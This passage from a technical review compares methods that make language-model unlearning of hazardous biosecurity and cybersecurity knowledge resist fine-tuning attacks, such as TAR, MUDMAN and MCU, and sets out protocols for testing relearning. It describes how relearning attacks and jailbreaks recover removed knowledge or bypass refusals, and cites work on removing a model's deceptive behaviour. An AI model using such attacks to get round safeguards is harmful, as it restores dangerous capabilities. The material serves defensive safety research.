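| LLMU | 29.9 → 61.3 | 30.1 → 44.3 | 27.6 → 41.3 | 65.5 / 67.0 / 66.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 → 64.9 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 65.8 / 67.6 / 66.8 |
| MLAC, adapted | 31.2 → 50.6 | 29.9 → 33.6 | 26.6 → 35.1 | 49.1 / 47.8 / 36.0 |
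| TAR | 28.1 → 35.2 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 54.7 / 56.5 / 60.7 |

Max Entropy, LLMU and RMU have no training adversary, and on biosecurity they lost most of their effect under attack. The adapted MLAC resisted better but caused severe disruption. TAR kept accuracy on all three subjects much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.6 points on average, while LLMU and RMU lowered it by between one and about two points.

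The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ controls this trade-off. With a weight of 4, the biosecurity model scored 54.7% on MMLU, and its WMDP accuracy after the attacks was 35.2%. With a weight of 1, it scored 62.5% on MMLU, but its WMDP accuracy after the attacks rose to 39.9%. A developer who can't accept a 12-point loss in general knowledge could therefore use the lower weight, which keeps most of the resistance with less than half the loss.

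Tamirisa and colleagues removed one stage of TAR at a time to measure what each of the two stages contributes. With only the initial safeguard, biosecurity accuracy fell to 27.3%, but the fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6%. With only the adversarial stage, accuracy was 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after them, a relearning gap of about minus 12 points. The full method had almost the same accuracy after the attacks.

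A negative gap is possible because the opposing loss penalises the weights that an attack produces, while the objective doesn't directly lower the main model's own score. The model can keep some of the knowledge and still perform badly after someone fine-tunes it. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR keeps forget accuracy low after an attack, retain accuracy is low too. That may be enough to frustrate an attacker, who is left with a poor model. But a low score after relearning can reflect general damage during fine-tuning, even if the original weights still hold the knowledge.

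The biosecurity model could still be fine-tuned on harmless data. Training it on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, users would have to keep forget-set material out of their own data or risk degrading the model.

### The opposing loss

MLAC opposes the adversary by reversing the sign of the adversary's loss. For a language model, this means maximising cross-entropy, the $-\log p$ loss of ordinary training. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make training diverge. It also impeded the adversary only for the first few steps of its run, after which the loss dropped and stayed low, even when they capped how much the main model could gain by raising it. When they maximised the entropy of the adversary's predictions instead, the main model eventually impeded the adversary at every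 step of its run.

Entropy is highest when a model spreads its predictions evenly over all tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the correct one then gets almost no probability and the cross-entropy is $\log 128{,}256$, or about 11.76. High entropy therefore implies high cross-entropy, but a model can also reach high cross-entropy by being confident about a wrong token. Such errors may be easier for an adversary to correct, which would explain why its loss recovered so quickly.

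The choice of loss doesn't remove the need for an adversary. The Max Entropy method in the table applies an entropy loss to the main model without training a copy as an adversary, and its biosecurity accuracy returned to 65.8% under attack.

MUDMAN's results on the choice of loss are mixed. Sondej and colleagues used pythia-14m, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, whose names give their approximate numbers of weights. In one task, the models had to unlearn how to write Python. The forget set was Python functions from CodeSearchNet, with comments and docstrings removed so that the models would not unlearn English as well, and the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the other task, the forget set was Pile-Bio, the molecular biology texts in a large training corpus called the Pile, and the retain set was the rest of the Pile. The team measured forget loss after relearning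 on both tasks. For Llama-3.2-1B, they also ran a separate biology experiment that measured accuracy on the 1,273 biosecurity questions of WMDP.

Maximising cross-entropy worked best in the forget-loss experiments, and maximising entropy worked best on WMDP. The forget-loss experiments may have favoured cross-entropy because they were scored by cross-entropy on the forget set, the same quantity the main model was trained to raise in the copy. WMDP accuracy depends on which answer the model picks, so it is closer to what a developer wants to know. The WMDP result and TAR's loss curves make entropy the better first choice for hazardous knowledge, although each result comes from only one model.

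Sondej and colleagues also tried to fix a weakness of cross-entropy. The main model can raise this loss by making some wrong token more likely, without weakening its tendency to produce the right one. Their alternative lowers the correct token's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) relative to the average of all logits. It beat both cross-entropy and entropy on some datasets but was unreliable on others.

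*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) switches off the entropy loss for each token whose entropy has reached a set fraction of the maximum. Those tokens then stop contributing to the weight updates, which should reduce disruption. BLADE's inner loop repairs performance on the retain set and does not simulate an attacker. The cutoff looks compatible with a training adversary, because the loss would switch on again whenever the copy relearned a token, but BLADE does not test this combination.

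### How long the copy should train

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps with held-out biosecurity text. In every case the attacker's loss stayed high before dropping, and longer inner loops kept it higher for longer. The protection lasted for many more steps than the attacks simulated in training. In a separate run against the full 64-step version, the attacker's loss stayed at or above 7 for all 1,000 steps, whereas an attack on LLMU succeeded in fewer than 20. Results beyond 500 steps deserve less weight, because Tamirisa and colleagues found after an outside re-test that resistance in that range varies with the order of the attacker's data.

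The TAR and MLAC results therefore both support a longer inner loop, but neither shows the length at which the benefit stops. Tamirisa and colleagues chose 64 steps to balance resistance against computation. Over 750 rounds, this came to 48,000 adversary training steps on an 8-billion-weight model, which they ran on eight A100 GPUs. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports that an inner loop of 16 steps made each training step take ten times as much computation. These demands are one reason to consider sharpness-aware minimisation, an alternative that needs less computation and that *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) includes in its comparisons.

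MUDMAN's single loop avoids most of this computation because the copy takes only one training step per iteration. Sondej and colleagues did not publish a direct comparison with TAR's nested loop at equal computation, but the single loop is still the more practical starting point for a developer with a small budget.

### One copy or several

The gradients from a single copy may depend on quirks of that copy's training. Sondej and colleagues therefore tried several adversaries at once, each a LoRA adapter on the main model. They held total computation constant and tuned both the number of adversaries and how often to fork them. Several briefly trained adapters did no better than a single adapter trained for longer. They suspect that the adapters duplicate training, because each has to relearn much the same things before its gradients become useful.

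TAR's results seem to favour the opposite conclusion. Its biosecurity version trains against six attacks, which combine three choices of text with two learning rates. One choice, training on retain text first and then switching to forget text, was added by Tamirisa and colleagues after attacks of this kind broke earlier versions of the method. With it included, average accuracy after attack fell from 44.9% to 35.2% across all 26 test attacks, and from 58.7% to 29.7% on the two that mix retain and forget text in this way.

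The two findings are compatible. Sondej and colleagues judged every method by one fixed relearning procedure, so resistance to a different kind of attack could not have improved a method's score. TAR's additional attack helped because it exposed the main model to a situation that the other attacks did not cover. More copies of the same adversary probably waste computation, while different data and learning rates are worth including if the developer doesn't know how an attacker will train. But TAR's six attacks all trained the full set of weights, and the finished model's resistance to LoRA attacks and to some unfamiliar learning rates was uneven.

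The training adversary can also be a LoRA adapter, which takes less memory than a full copy of the model. Because the adapter sits on top of the main model's weights, every update to the main model also changes the adversary, which may reduce the need for forking. Sondej and colleagues found that LoRA adversaries did worse than full copies overall but were sometimes competitive, and they recommend considering them when memory is the bottleneck. In MUDMAN the memory saving is modest, because a full copy stores only the matrices that the method trains.

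Another way to keep a full copy up to date is adversary decay, which moves the copy's weights slightly towards the main model's on every loop:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \delta(\theta - \phi)$$

The constant $\delta$ sets how strongly the copy decays toward the main model. At zero, the copy trains freely, and at one, it turns back into the main model. Sondej and colleagues found that removing this decay greatly weakened unlearning in one set of Python experiments, and they call the decay one of their most promising ideas. But it was unreliable on other datasets, and they dropped it from the final algorithm. Their main forget-loss comparisons still used a version with decay, so those results don't describe exactly the method they recommend.

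The design that takes the least compute locates the unwanted circuit once and uses no copy of the model. It suits only a short run, because the circuit's recorded location goes out of date as training changes the model.

### Which weights to train and how far to move them

TAR trains all the weights, while MUDMAN trains only the matrices that control which neurons become active. Sondej and colleagues compared these matrices with other parts of the network by measuring forget loss after relearning. In the two newer models, the gating matrices gave the most consistent results. The value and output matrices in the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, were also plausible candidates. The query and key matrices, which determine which tokens each token draws information from, and the second matrix of each MLP caused so much disruption that it was better to leave them unchanged.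 The researchers could not compare the query, key and value matrices separately in pythia-14m, because that model stores them together.

The evidence for normalising the unlearning gradient comes from pythia-14m on the Python task. A search program tried 600 combinations of settings for each version, and Sondej and colleagues averaged the last 50 completed trials. Each trial had 600 passes for unlearning and 300 for relearning. A higher forget loss means that less of the skill came back:

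| Normalisation | Forget loss after relearning |
|---|---|
| None | 4.80 ± 0.14 |
| Each matrix separately | 7.61 ± 0.48 |
| One norm, after masking | 7.60 ± 0.49 |
| One norm, before masking | 8.51 ± 0.55 |

Every form of normalisation did much better than none. The three forms differ too little to rank with confidence, particularly since the trials in a search are not independent. MUDMAN normalises before masking mainly because the code is simpler. Normalisation also makes the other settings easier to tune, which matters when a developer can't run hundreds of trials.

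### MUDMAN's gain over TAR

Sondej and colleagues claim in their abstract that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%, but they don't specify there which measure this is based on. They compared five versions of the training loop: full MUDMAN, MUDMAN without the adversary, MUDMAN without masking, MUDMAN without normalisation, and an adapted TAR. They ran a separate automated search for good settings for each version and gave every trial the same amount of computation.

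Removing Disruption Masking did by far the most harm, and masking accounts for most of the improvement over TAR. The adversary and normalisation usually helped in the forget-loss experiments, but not for every combination of model and dataset. On WMDP both clearly helped. Scores there should be compared with the 43.5% that the original Llama-3.2-1B scored after the same relearning on Pile-Bio. It had scored about 45% before relearning, so the relearning text did not teach the model to answer more of the questions. These results support combining an adversary with masking, but they provide much less evidence that MUDMAN's way of training the adversary is better than TAR's. In the follow-up work on CIR, robustness could collapse after the retain loss had risen by as little as 0.1%, which also suggests that the gain comes mainly from avoiding disruption.

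Unlike the published method, the version of TAR in this comparison ran in a single loop, without the nested 64-step attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had found important, and lacked the initial safeguard. The missing safeguard probably matters less than it seems, because removing it in TAR's own ablation changed biosecurity accuracy after the attacks by only 0.3 points, and MUDMAN's WMDP experiment also measured accuracy after relearning.

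The limits on computation and disruption probably mattered more. The WMDP trials allowed only 480 passes for unlearning, whereas the published TAR used 48,000 adversary steps. Sondej and colleagues also accepted at most a one-point drop on MMLU, excluding questions on biology and health. The published TAR lost about ten times as much. The 40% is therefore a result for TAR's core idea with little computation and little disruption allowed. Holding disruption equal is still a fair way to compare methods, and many developers would insist on such a limit.

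The two papers also used different attacks and model sizes. Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN by relearning with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, for 240 passes in the WMDP experiment. They also tried LoRA, but the results varied too much between runs to compare methods. The TAR paper used up to 26 attacks with different settings. MUDMAN's models had 14 million to about 1 billion weights, while TAR's had 8 billion. A developer could reasonably add masking to a TAR-style inner loop, since masking changes only how the main model uses the gradient. The published comparison does not show how well that combination would work on a large model or against varied attacks.

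### Tendencies are harder than knowledge

Whether a training adversary helps may depend on what the developer wants to remove. When Sondej and colleagues tried to unlearn a tendency to cruelty, the adversary did not help at all. Their forget set contained questions about animal abuse and harmful answers to them from the BeaverTails dataset, and their retain set contained benign answers from the same dataset. Masking helped somewhat, and the largest improvement came from replacing the selective logit loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers suggest that cruelty may be more "shallow" in the network than a skill such as programming. If so, unlearning may not leave behind the dormant circuits that an adversary is supposed to reactivate.

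Using TAR to protect refusals gave a similarly weak result. The opposing loss rewarded the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack. After five attacks with toxic conversations, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before the attacks, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one, with a success rate of 31.4% against 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is flexible, but the gain is small given these drawbacks.

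Tang and Khanna had more success removing deception from two reasoning models of 32 billion weights each. They trained the models to stop affirming falsehoods when a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, pressured them to. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers could restore most of the behaviour. They then added a simulated attack of 16 steps at the attacker's learning rate to the training, and rewarded the main model if honest answers remained likely afterwards. The models withstood the ten-step attack this training had prepared them for, but became worse at using legitimate context, which includes following harmless instructions and keeping secrets when asked.

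## Running the relearning test on a finished model

A finished model needs a separate test because its resistance to the adversary used in training is a poor guide to how well it will resist other attackers. The evaluator trains the test adversary by ordinary fine-tuning. Comparing results is harder, because the same run can make a method look strong or weak depending on which number the evaluator reports.

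### The procedure

1. Freeze the unlearned checkpoint, meaning the saved weights that the developer intends to release.
2. Score the checkpoint and the original model on questions about the forget set and on a retain benchmark such as MMLU.
3. Write down the relearning budget: the text, the weights to train, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the steps at which to score the copy.
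4. Copy the checkpoint's weights and train the copy within that budget.
5. At each scoring step, put the copy through both tests from step 2.
6. Repeat the run several times, each time with a fresh copy and a different random seed. The seed sets the order of the training text and, with LoRA, the adapter's starting values.
7. Put the original model through the same training and scoring as a control.
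8. Report the whole curve for every run, on the forget questions and on the retain benchmark.

The original model has to score well above chance in step 2, or there is no knowledge for the test to measure. Sondej and colleagues ran their WMDP experiment only on Llama-3.2-1B because their two smaller models did no better than guessing. Llama-3.2-1B scored about 45%, which leaves only 20 points above chance in which to tell methods apart.

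Fixing the training budget beforehand stops evaluators from ending a run early to make the unlearning look durable, or from adjusting the learning rate until some of the unlearned knowledge returns. Searching over attack settings can legitimately strengthen the test, but the evaluator should also plan the size of the search in advance.

Scoring at intervals matters because a copy's accuracy can peak and then fall as training continues. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with this by training for 100 epochs on the WMDP subjects, averaging accuracy over windows of ten epochs and reporting the highest average. Using the peak slightly favours the attacker, since some peaks are due to chance. Averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the evaluator should calculate the control's peak in the same way.

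The scoring rule also has to stay the same throughout. Sondej and colleagues marked the model's most probable answer to each WMDP question right or wrong. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* instead averages the probability the model gives the correct option, which captures partial changes. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each, it scores 1 on that question under the first rule and 0.4 under the second.

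The control shows how the relearning text affects a model that never lost the knowledge. If the original model's score rises from 60% to 66%, it probably learned something new from the text, and the unlearned copy may have learned the same thing. The control can't show how fast a model would learn the subject for the first time; measuring that requires a reference model.

### Measures of recovery

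Suppose an evaluator tests two unlearning methods, A and B, on four-option questions. These invented curves show accuracy in percent:

| Training steps | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (control) | 60 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Method A | 25 | 29 | 33 | 37 | 40 |
| Method B | 38 | 42 | 44 | 45 | 45 |

Four common ways of summarising the curves disagree about which method is better:

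| Measure | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-relearning accuracy | 40% | 45% | A |
| Relearning gap | 15 points | 7 points | B |
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | 43% | 32% | B |
| Steps to reach 42% | more than 200 | 25 | A |

Someone who steals or downloads the model cares about what it can do after the attack. A is better by that measure, because its copy answers 40% of the questions correctly and B's answers 45%. B has the smaller gap only because it removed less in the first place, and a method that does nothing has a gap of about zero.

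Accuracy after relearning is the best single measure, but it doesn't show the copy's starting accuracy or whether accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Method A gained three points in its last 100 steps, while Method B had levelled off. A might overtake B with more training, and this possibility is visible only in a plot of accuracy over the course of relearning.

The share of lost accuracy recovered puts the gap in proportion to what unlearning took away. If $O$ is the original model's accuracy, $U$ the accuracy after unlearning and $R$ the accuracy after relearning, the share is

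$$\frac{R-U}{O-U}$$

The recovered share is 15/35 for A and 7/22 for B. If relearning changes the control, the control's final accuracy is a better value for $O$. The share is useful for showing that a method failed completely, since a value near 100% means the copy is back at the original level. It is unreliable when unlearning barely lowered the score, because the denominator is close to zero and one or two questions can change the result a lot. It also doesn't measure how much knowledge unlearning left in place. A method that lowers accuracy from 60% to 58% and keeps it there during relearning has a recovered share of zero, even though nearly all the knowledge remains available.

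The number of training steps needed to reach a threshold measures the attacker's effort. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about models that process images as well as text in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*. They argue that if a few forget-set samples quickly bring the knowledge back, unlearning only obfuscated it. A step count means little without the learning rate and batch size, and it depends heavily on the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 42%, B needs to gain only four points, while A needs 17. A run that never reaches the threshold gives only a lower limit on the number of steps needed.

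Forget loss after relearning is the copy's average $-\log p$ per token on forget-set text. It can detect changes too small to alter any multiple-choice answer, and Sondej and colleagues used it on their Python task because it distinguished methods with little noise. However, the average doesn't show which tokens have high loss. If 100 tokens start with a loss of 2 and five of them rise to 42, the average doubles to 4, although the model predicts the other 95 as well as before. Sondej and colleagues recommend examining the loss token by token, since the aim should be a high loss on all the unwanted tokens.

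A model can also have a high loss on the forget text and still answer questions on the subject correctly, so an evaluator who looks only at the loss may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on several models. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on the WMDP forget text by about $10^{31}$, which corresponds to a rise of roughly 71 in the average loss per token. The model still answered 64.1% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 69.8% for the original.

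### Matching the starting accuracy

The reversal between A and B also occurs in published results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which directs unlearning towards less prominent directions in the model's activations. In its tests on cybersecurity questions, a model unlearned with RMU, CIR and MCU rose from 31.7% to 43.3% after relearning, a gap of 11.6 points. A model unlearned with CIR and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original values, rose from 20.2% to 37.2%. This gap was larger, at 17.0 points, but the attacker's final model scored about six points lower.

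The paper acknowledges that gaps are hard to compare when methods start from different accuracies. It therefore includes a matched comparison of MLP Breaking and CIR with and without MCU. Both versions ran up to the same limit on disruption, which the paper measures as loss on Wikipedia text. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch, attacked each one separately and compared the pair with nearly equal forget accuracy. The cybersecurity results, in percent, were:

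| Comparison | Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | Without MCU | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| Main results | With MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Matched | Without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| Matched | With MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 |

Matching the checkpoints reduced MCU's advantage in the gap from 11.3 points to 6.6, so much of that advantage had come from the unequal starting points. Its advantage in post-relearning accuracy barely changed, from 5.6 points to 6.3, so the benefit to a defender was real. On biosecurity, the matched checkpoints ended at 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it.

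To apply the same procedure to the invented case, the evaluator would continue unlearning with method B until it also scored 25%, then attack it again. B would be the better method if its copy ended below 40% and the extra unlearning didn't do too much damage elsewhere. Methods matched on score may still need different amounts of computation. The MCU version took 208 unlearning steps to reach its matched cybersecurity checkpoint, and the version without MCU took 96.

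### Matching disruption

Methods must also be compared at equal levels of damage to general ability, because almost any method can lower post-relearning accuracy by damaging the model more. In the biosecurity results of *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, adding sharpness-aware minimisation to RMU and CIR cut post-relearning accuracy from 47.6% to 33.0%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.7% to 57.2%. A developer can't tell from these results whether the added technique removes knowledge more thoroughly or just damages general ability more.

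In both cases the loss on Wikipedia text stayed within 1% of its original value, so both models would have passed a limit on that loss. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU. If the limit had been a maximum drop of two points from that score, only the model with sharpness-aware minimisation would have failed. It is safer to set limits on both text loss and a capability benchmark, and to include subjects close to the forget set.

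Sondej and colleagues built the limit into their search for good settings. In the forget-loss experiments, they stopped and rejected any trial in which the retain loss rose more than 0.05 above its starting value, a margin meant to allow for random fluctuations. For the WMDP experiment, the main text describes a maximum drop of one percentage point on MMLU. They sampled the MMLU answers from the model's predicted probabilities. If they had always used the top answer, a tiny change in the weights could have flipped several answers at once and made rejection erratic.

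An appendix gives a different rule for the WMDP runs, based on pausing and rejecting trials by retain loss. The released configuration files have the exact rule for anyone repeating the experiment. Either rule keeps a method from scoring well only by damaging the model, since trials that break the limit don't count towards its score.

Limits of this kind work well for comparing methods in a large search. Plotting post-relearning accuracy against MMLU accuracy is more practical when an evaluator has only a few finished models from different developers. One model is clearly better if it has less recoverable knowledge and at least as much general ability. If it has less of both, the choice depends on how much general ability the developer is willing to give up.

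### Two published protocols

The relearning tests for MUDMAN and TRIAGE, the evaluation framework of Ataee and Triantafillou, are both small enough to repeat:

| Setting | MUDMAN's WMDP run | TRIAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Relearning text | Pile-Bio | 50 documents from the forget corpus |
| Length | 240 forward or backward passes | 5 epochs, at most 500 steps |
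| Optimiser | Plain SGD | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 3e-4 | 1e-5, with warm-up and linear decay |
| LoRA | No | Yes, rank 16 |
| Forget questions | 1,273 on biosecurity | 1,273 on biosecurity and 1,987 on cybersecurity |

The learning rates for SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and AdamW are not comparable, because SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while AdamW rescales each weight's step using the size of recent gradients.

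MUDMAN's run consisted of 480 passes of unlearning followed by 120 training steps of relearning, each with one forward and one backward pass. Because these trials were longer than earlier ones, Sondej and colleagues searched only over the unlearning and retain learning rates and took the other settings from previous searches. Each reported accuracy is the average over the last 60 trials that stayed within the disruption limit.

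TRIAGE gives a copy of every checkpoint the same short training run of five epochs on 50 documents, in batches of four. If each document is one training example, that comes to about 63 steps, well under the 500-step cap. The LoRA adapter has a scaling factor of 32 and dropout of 0.05, and it attaches to the same attention and MLP matrices that most of the unlearning methods changed. The learning rate rises over the first 3% of training and then falls linearly. Ataee and Triantafillou chose a rate at the low end of those in earlier work and did not vary it. They wanted to see how easily knowledge returns, and they expected a stronger attack to recover more from every checkpoint.

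Even this mild attack restored most of the models. The table gives some of the Llama-3.1-8B results in percent. The original model scored 69.8% on the biosecurity questions and 65.7% on general MMLU, which leaves out the subjects closest to the forget set. ATU (Align-then-Unlearn) is one of three methods that barely changed the model.

| Method | Biosecurity before | Biosecurity after | Gap | Share recovered | General MMLU after |
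|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8 | 70.5 | 0.7 | undefined | 66.5 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 5.7 | 100 | 65.7 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 16.5 | 98 | 64.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 36.5 | 99 | 64.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 0 | 28.7 |

DPO, NPO and RMU all failed completely. Their relearning gaps differ only because they started from different accuracies, so DPO did not resist the attack better than RMU, even though its gap was one-sixth the size. The ATU result shows that an almost unchanged model learned very little from the 50 documents, so nearly all of RMU's 36.5-point gain must have come from knowledge it already had.

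Ataee and Triantafillou measure recovery as the gap averaged over biosecurity and cybersecurity. Across their 11 checkpoints, recovery tended to be larger in models whose internal sensitivity to forget text had changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the measure itself, because a model that unlearning barely changes loses almost no accuracy for relearning to restore.

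### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that an evaluator could have asked about the subject. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MUDMAN's control scored 43.5% on 1,273 questions, so its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. With 100 questions, the standard error would be about 5 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so we could not distinguish 43.5% from 50% with the smaller test.

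If we treat the two scores as independent, the five-point difference between methods A and B has a standard error of about 2 points on a test of 1,273 questions and 7 points on a test of 100. The larger test gives reasonable evidence that A is better, but the smaller one gives almost none.

The relearning gap compares two scores on the same questions, which usually makes it more precise than this calculation suggests. If $b$ questions change from wrong to right and $c$ change from right to wrong, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

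$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a copy goes from 30 to 40 correct answers out of 100 by getting 14 questions right that it had missed and missing 4 that it had got right. The standard error of that 10-point gap is 4.1 points when the answers are compared question by question, but 6.7 if the evaluator treats the two scores as independent. Two methods tested on the same questions can be compared the same way, so evaluators should keep the answers to individual questions.

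Small test sets are common. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measures recovery on about 41 cybersecurity questions, a fifth of its 203. With so few questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 36% could be as high as 7.5 points, although scoring by probability will usually make it smaller. MCU's matched advantage of 6.3 points would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because MCU also lowered post-relearning accuracy on biosecurity questions and in two other model families, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

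Retain scores can also come from small test sets. In TRIAGE's relearning results, accuracy on computer security, a subject closely related to the cybersecurity forget set, changes in steps of five points, which implies about 20 questions. The DPO model's rise from 70% to 80% on that subject is therefore a change of about two answers.

More training runs do not reduce this error. The 60 trials behind each of MUDMAN's WMDP scores were all scored on the same 1,273 questions, so averaging them reduces the noise from differences between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The trials also used different unlearning settings, so their spread doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated one attack with new seeds.

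### Signs of a faulty test

If the control does not improve, the evaluator has reason to check the training. The original model may already know everything in the relearning text that bears on the questions, which would be harmless. But the learning rate may also be too low, or the text may be unrelated to the questions, and then an unlearned copy would not recover any knowledge left in its weights. The evaluator can find out by adding a checkpoint that is known to be fragile. RMU served this purpose in TRIAGE, where it recovered 36.5 points, which showed that the budget was large enough to bring back suppressed knowledge. MUDMAN's control fell from about 45% to 43.5%, roughly one standard error, so the control alone can't show that 240 passes were enough.

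The copy's general ability may also collapse. If the control collapses too, the learning rate is probably too high, and the evaluator should repeat the test with a lower one. If only the unlearned copy collapses, as tended to happen with TAR, the collapse hinders an attacker but isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

Sometimes the collapse happened before relearning began, as with gradient ascent in TRIAGE. The gap was zero because the model could no longer answer questions on any subject. That model and a GradDiff model each got 314 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions and 528 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions right, which suggests that each chose one letter for every question. Counting how often a model chooses each option is a quick way to check for this. Such damage is not always permanent. On another model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent had also reduced accuracy to chance on both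 forget and general questions, yet the same attack recovered an average of 16.5 points across the two forget subjects.

When results differ between seeds, a single run can't support a conclusion. Sondej and colleagues got erratic results with LoRA, which they suspected came from lucky starting values in some adapters, so they used only plain SGD. That made sense for ranking methods with little noise. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is safe to release should keep the noisy attack, run more seeds and report the highest recovery alongside the average, because an attacker can also keep trying until a run succeeds.

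## Choosing what the test adversary trains on

The meaning of a rise in accuracy depends on the training text. When that text contains some of the tested answers, as in Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter test, the copy may have learned them from the text. But suppose the text covers other events and gives no clue to the year the World Health Organization was founded. If the copy now correctly answers 1948, which the unlearned model could not, this suggests that the information was still in the weights. High accuracy over many such questions would rule out lucky guessing, which could explain a single correct answer.

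### Deeb and Roger's split

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this reasoning. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, treated as a random quantity, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would differ only through the randomness of training. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

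Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, so knowing all but one of them wouldn't help someone guess the last. They divide the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. In the attack, called Retraining on T (RTT), the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model on T, and the evaluator tests it on V. Unlearning treated both groups alike, so training that uncovers hidden facts in T should also uncover those in V, without teaching the copy anything in V.

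They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | What keeps T and V independent |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Each question concerns a separate event |
| MMLU | Academic questions | T and V come from different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | A filter removes overlapping questions |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | The years are random |

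Filtering for this independence can remove much of a dataset, and it left only 785 of 3,260 WMDP questions. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill through a repeated template, then compared the rest by text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They discarded close pairs aggressively and acknowledge that most of the discarded questions did not really overlap. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. The attacker trained on four, and the fifth served as V.

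Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: GradDiff, RMU and Random Incorrect Answer (RIA), which trains the model on sentences that state wrong answers. For unlearning, GPT-4o rewrote the questions as plain sentences, while RTT and the final test used multiple choice. They set the strength of each method so that retain accuracy fell by at most 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to 57%.

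Their main measure compares the unlearned copy with the original model after both have trained on T:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT}}{\text{original model's accuracy on V after RTT}}$$

On the three datasets of facts that Llama 3 had learned in pre-training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. The ratio doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 70%, a copy that scored 25% by guessing every answer would have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%, which is still 81% of the original's margin over chance.

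Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset strongly enough to drop retain accuracy to 25%, RTT still restored high forget accuracy.

The results were different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach Llama 3 by fine-tuning because it had never seen them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and RIA had rates below 35%. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, those two copies must have scored below 35% on V. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after training on T, so by this test the two methods came close to removing them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests on facts taught this way can make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pre-training.

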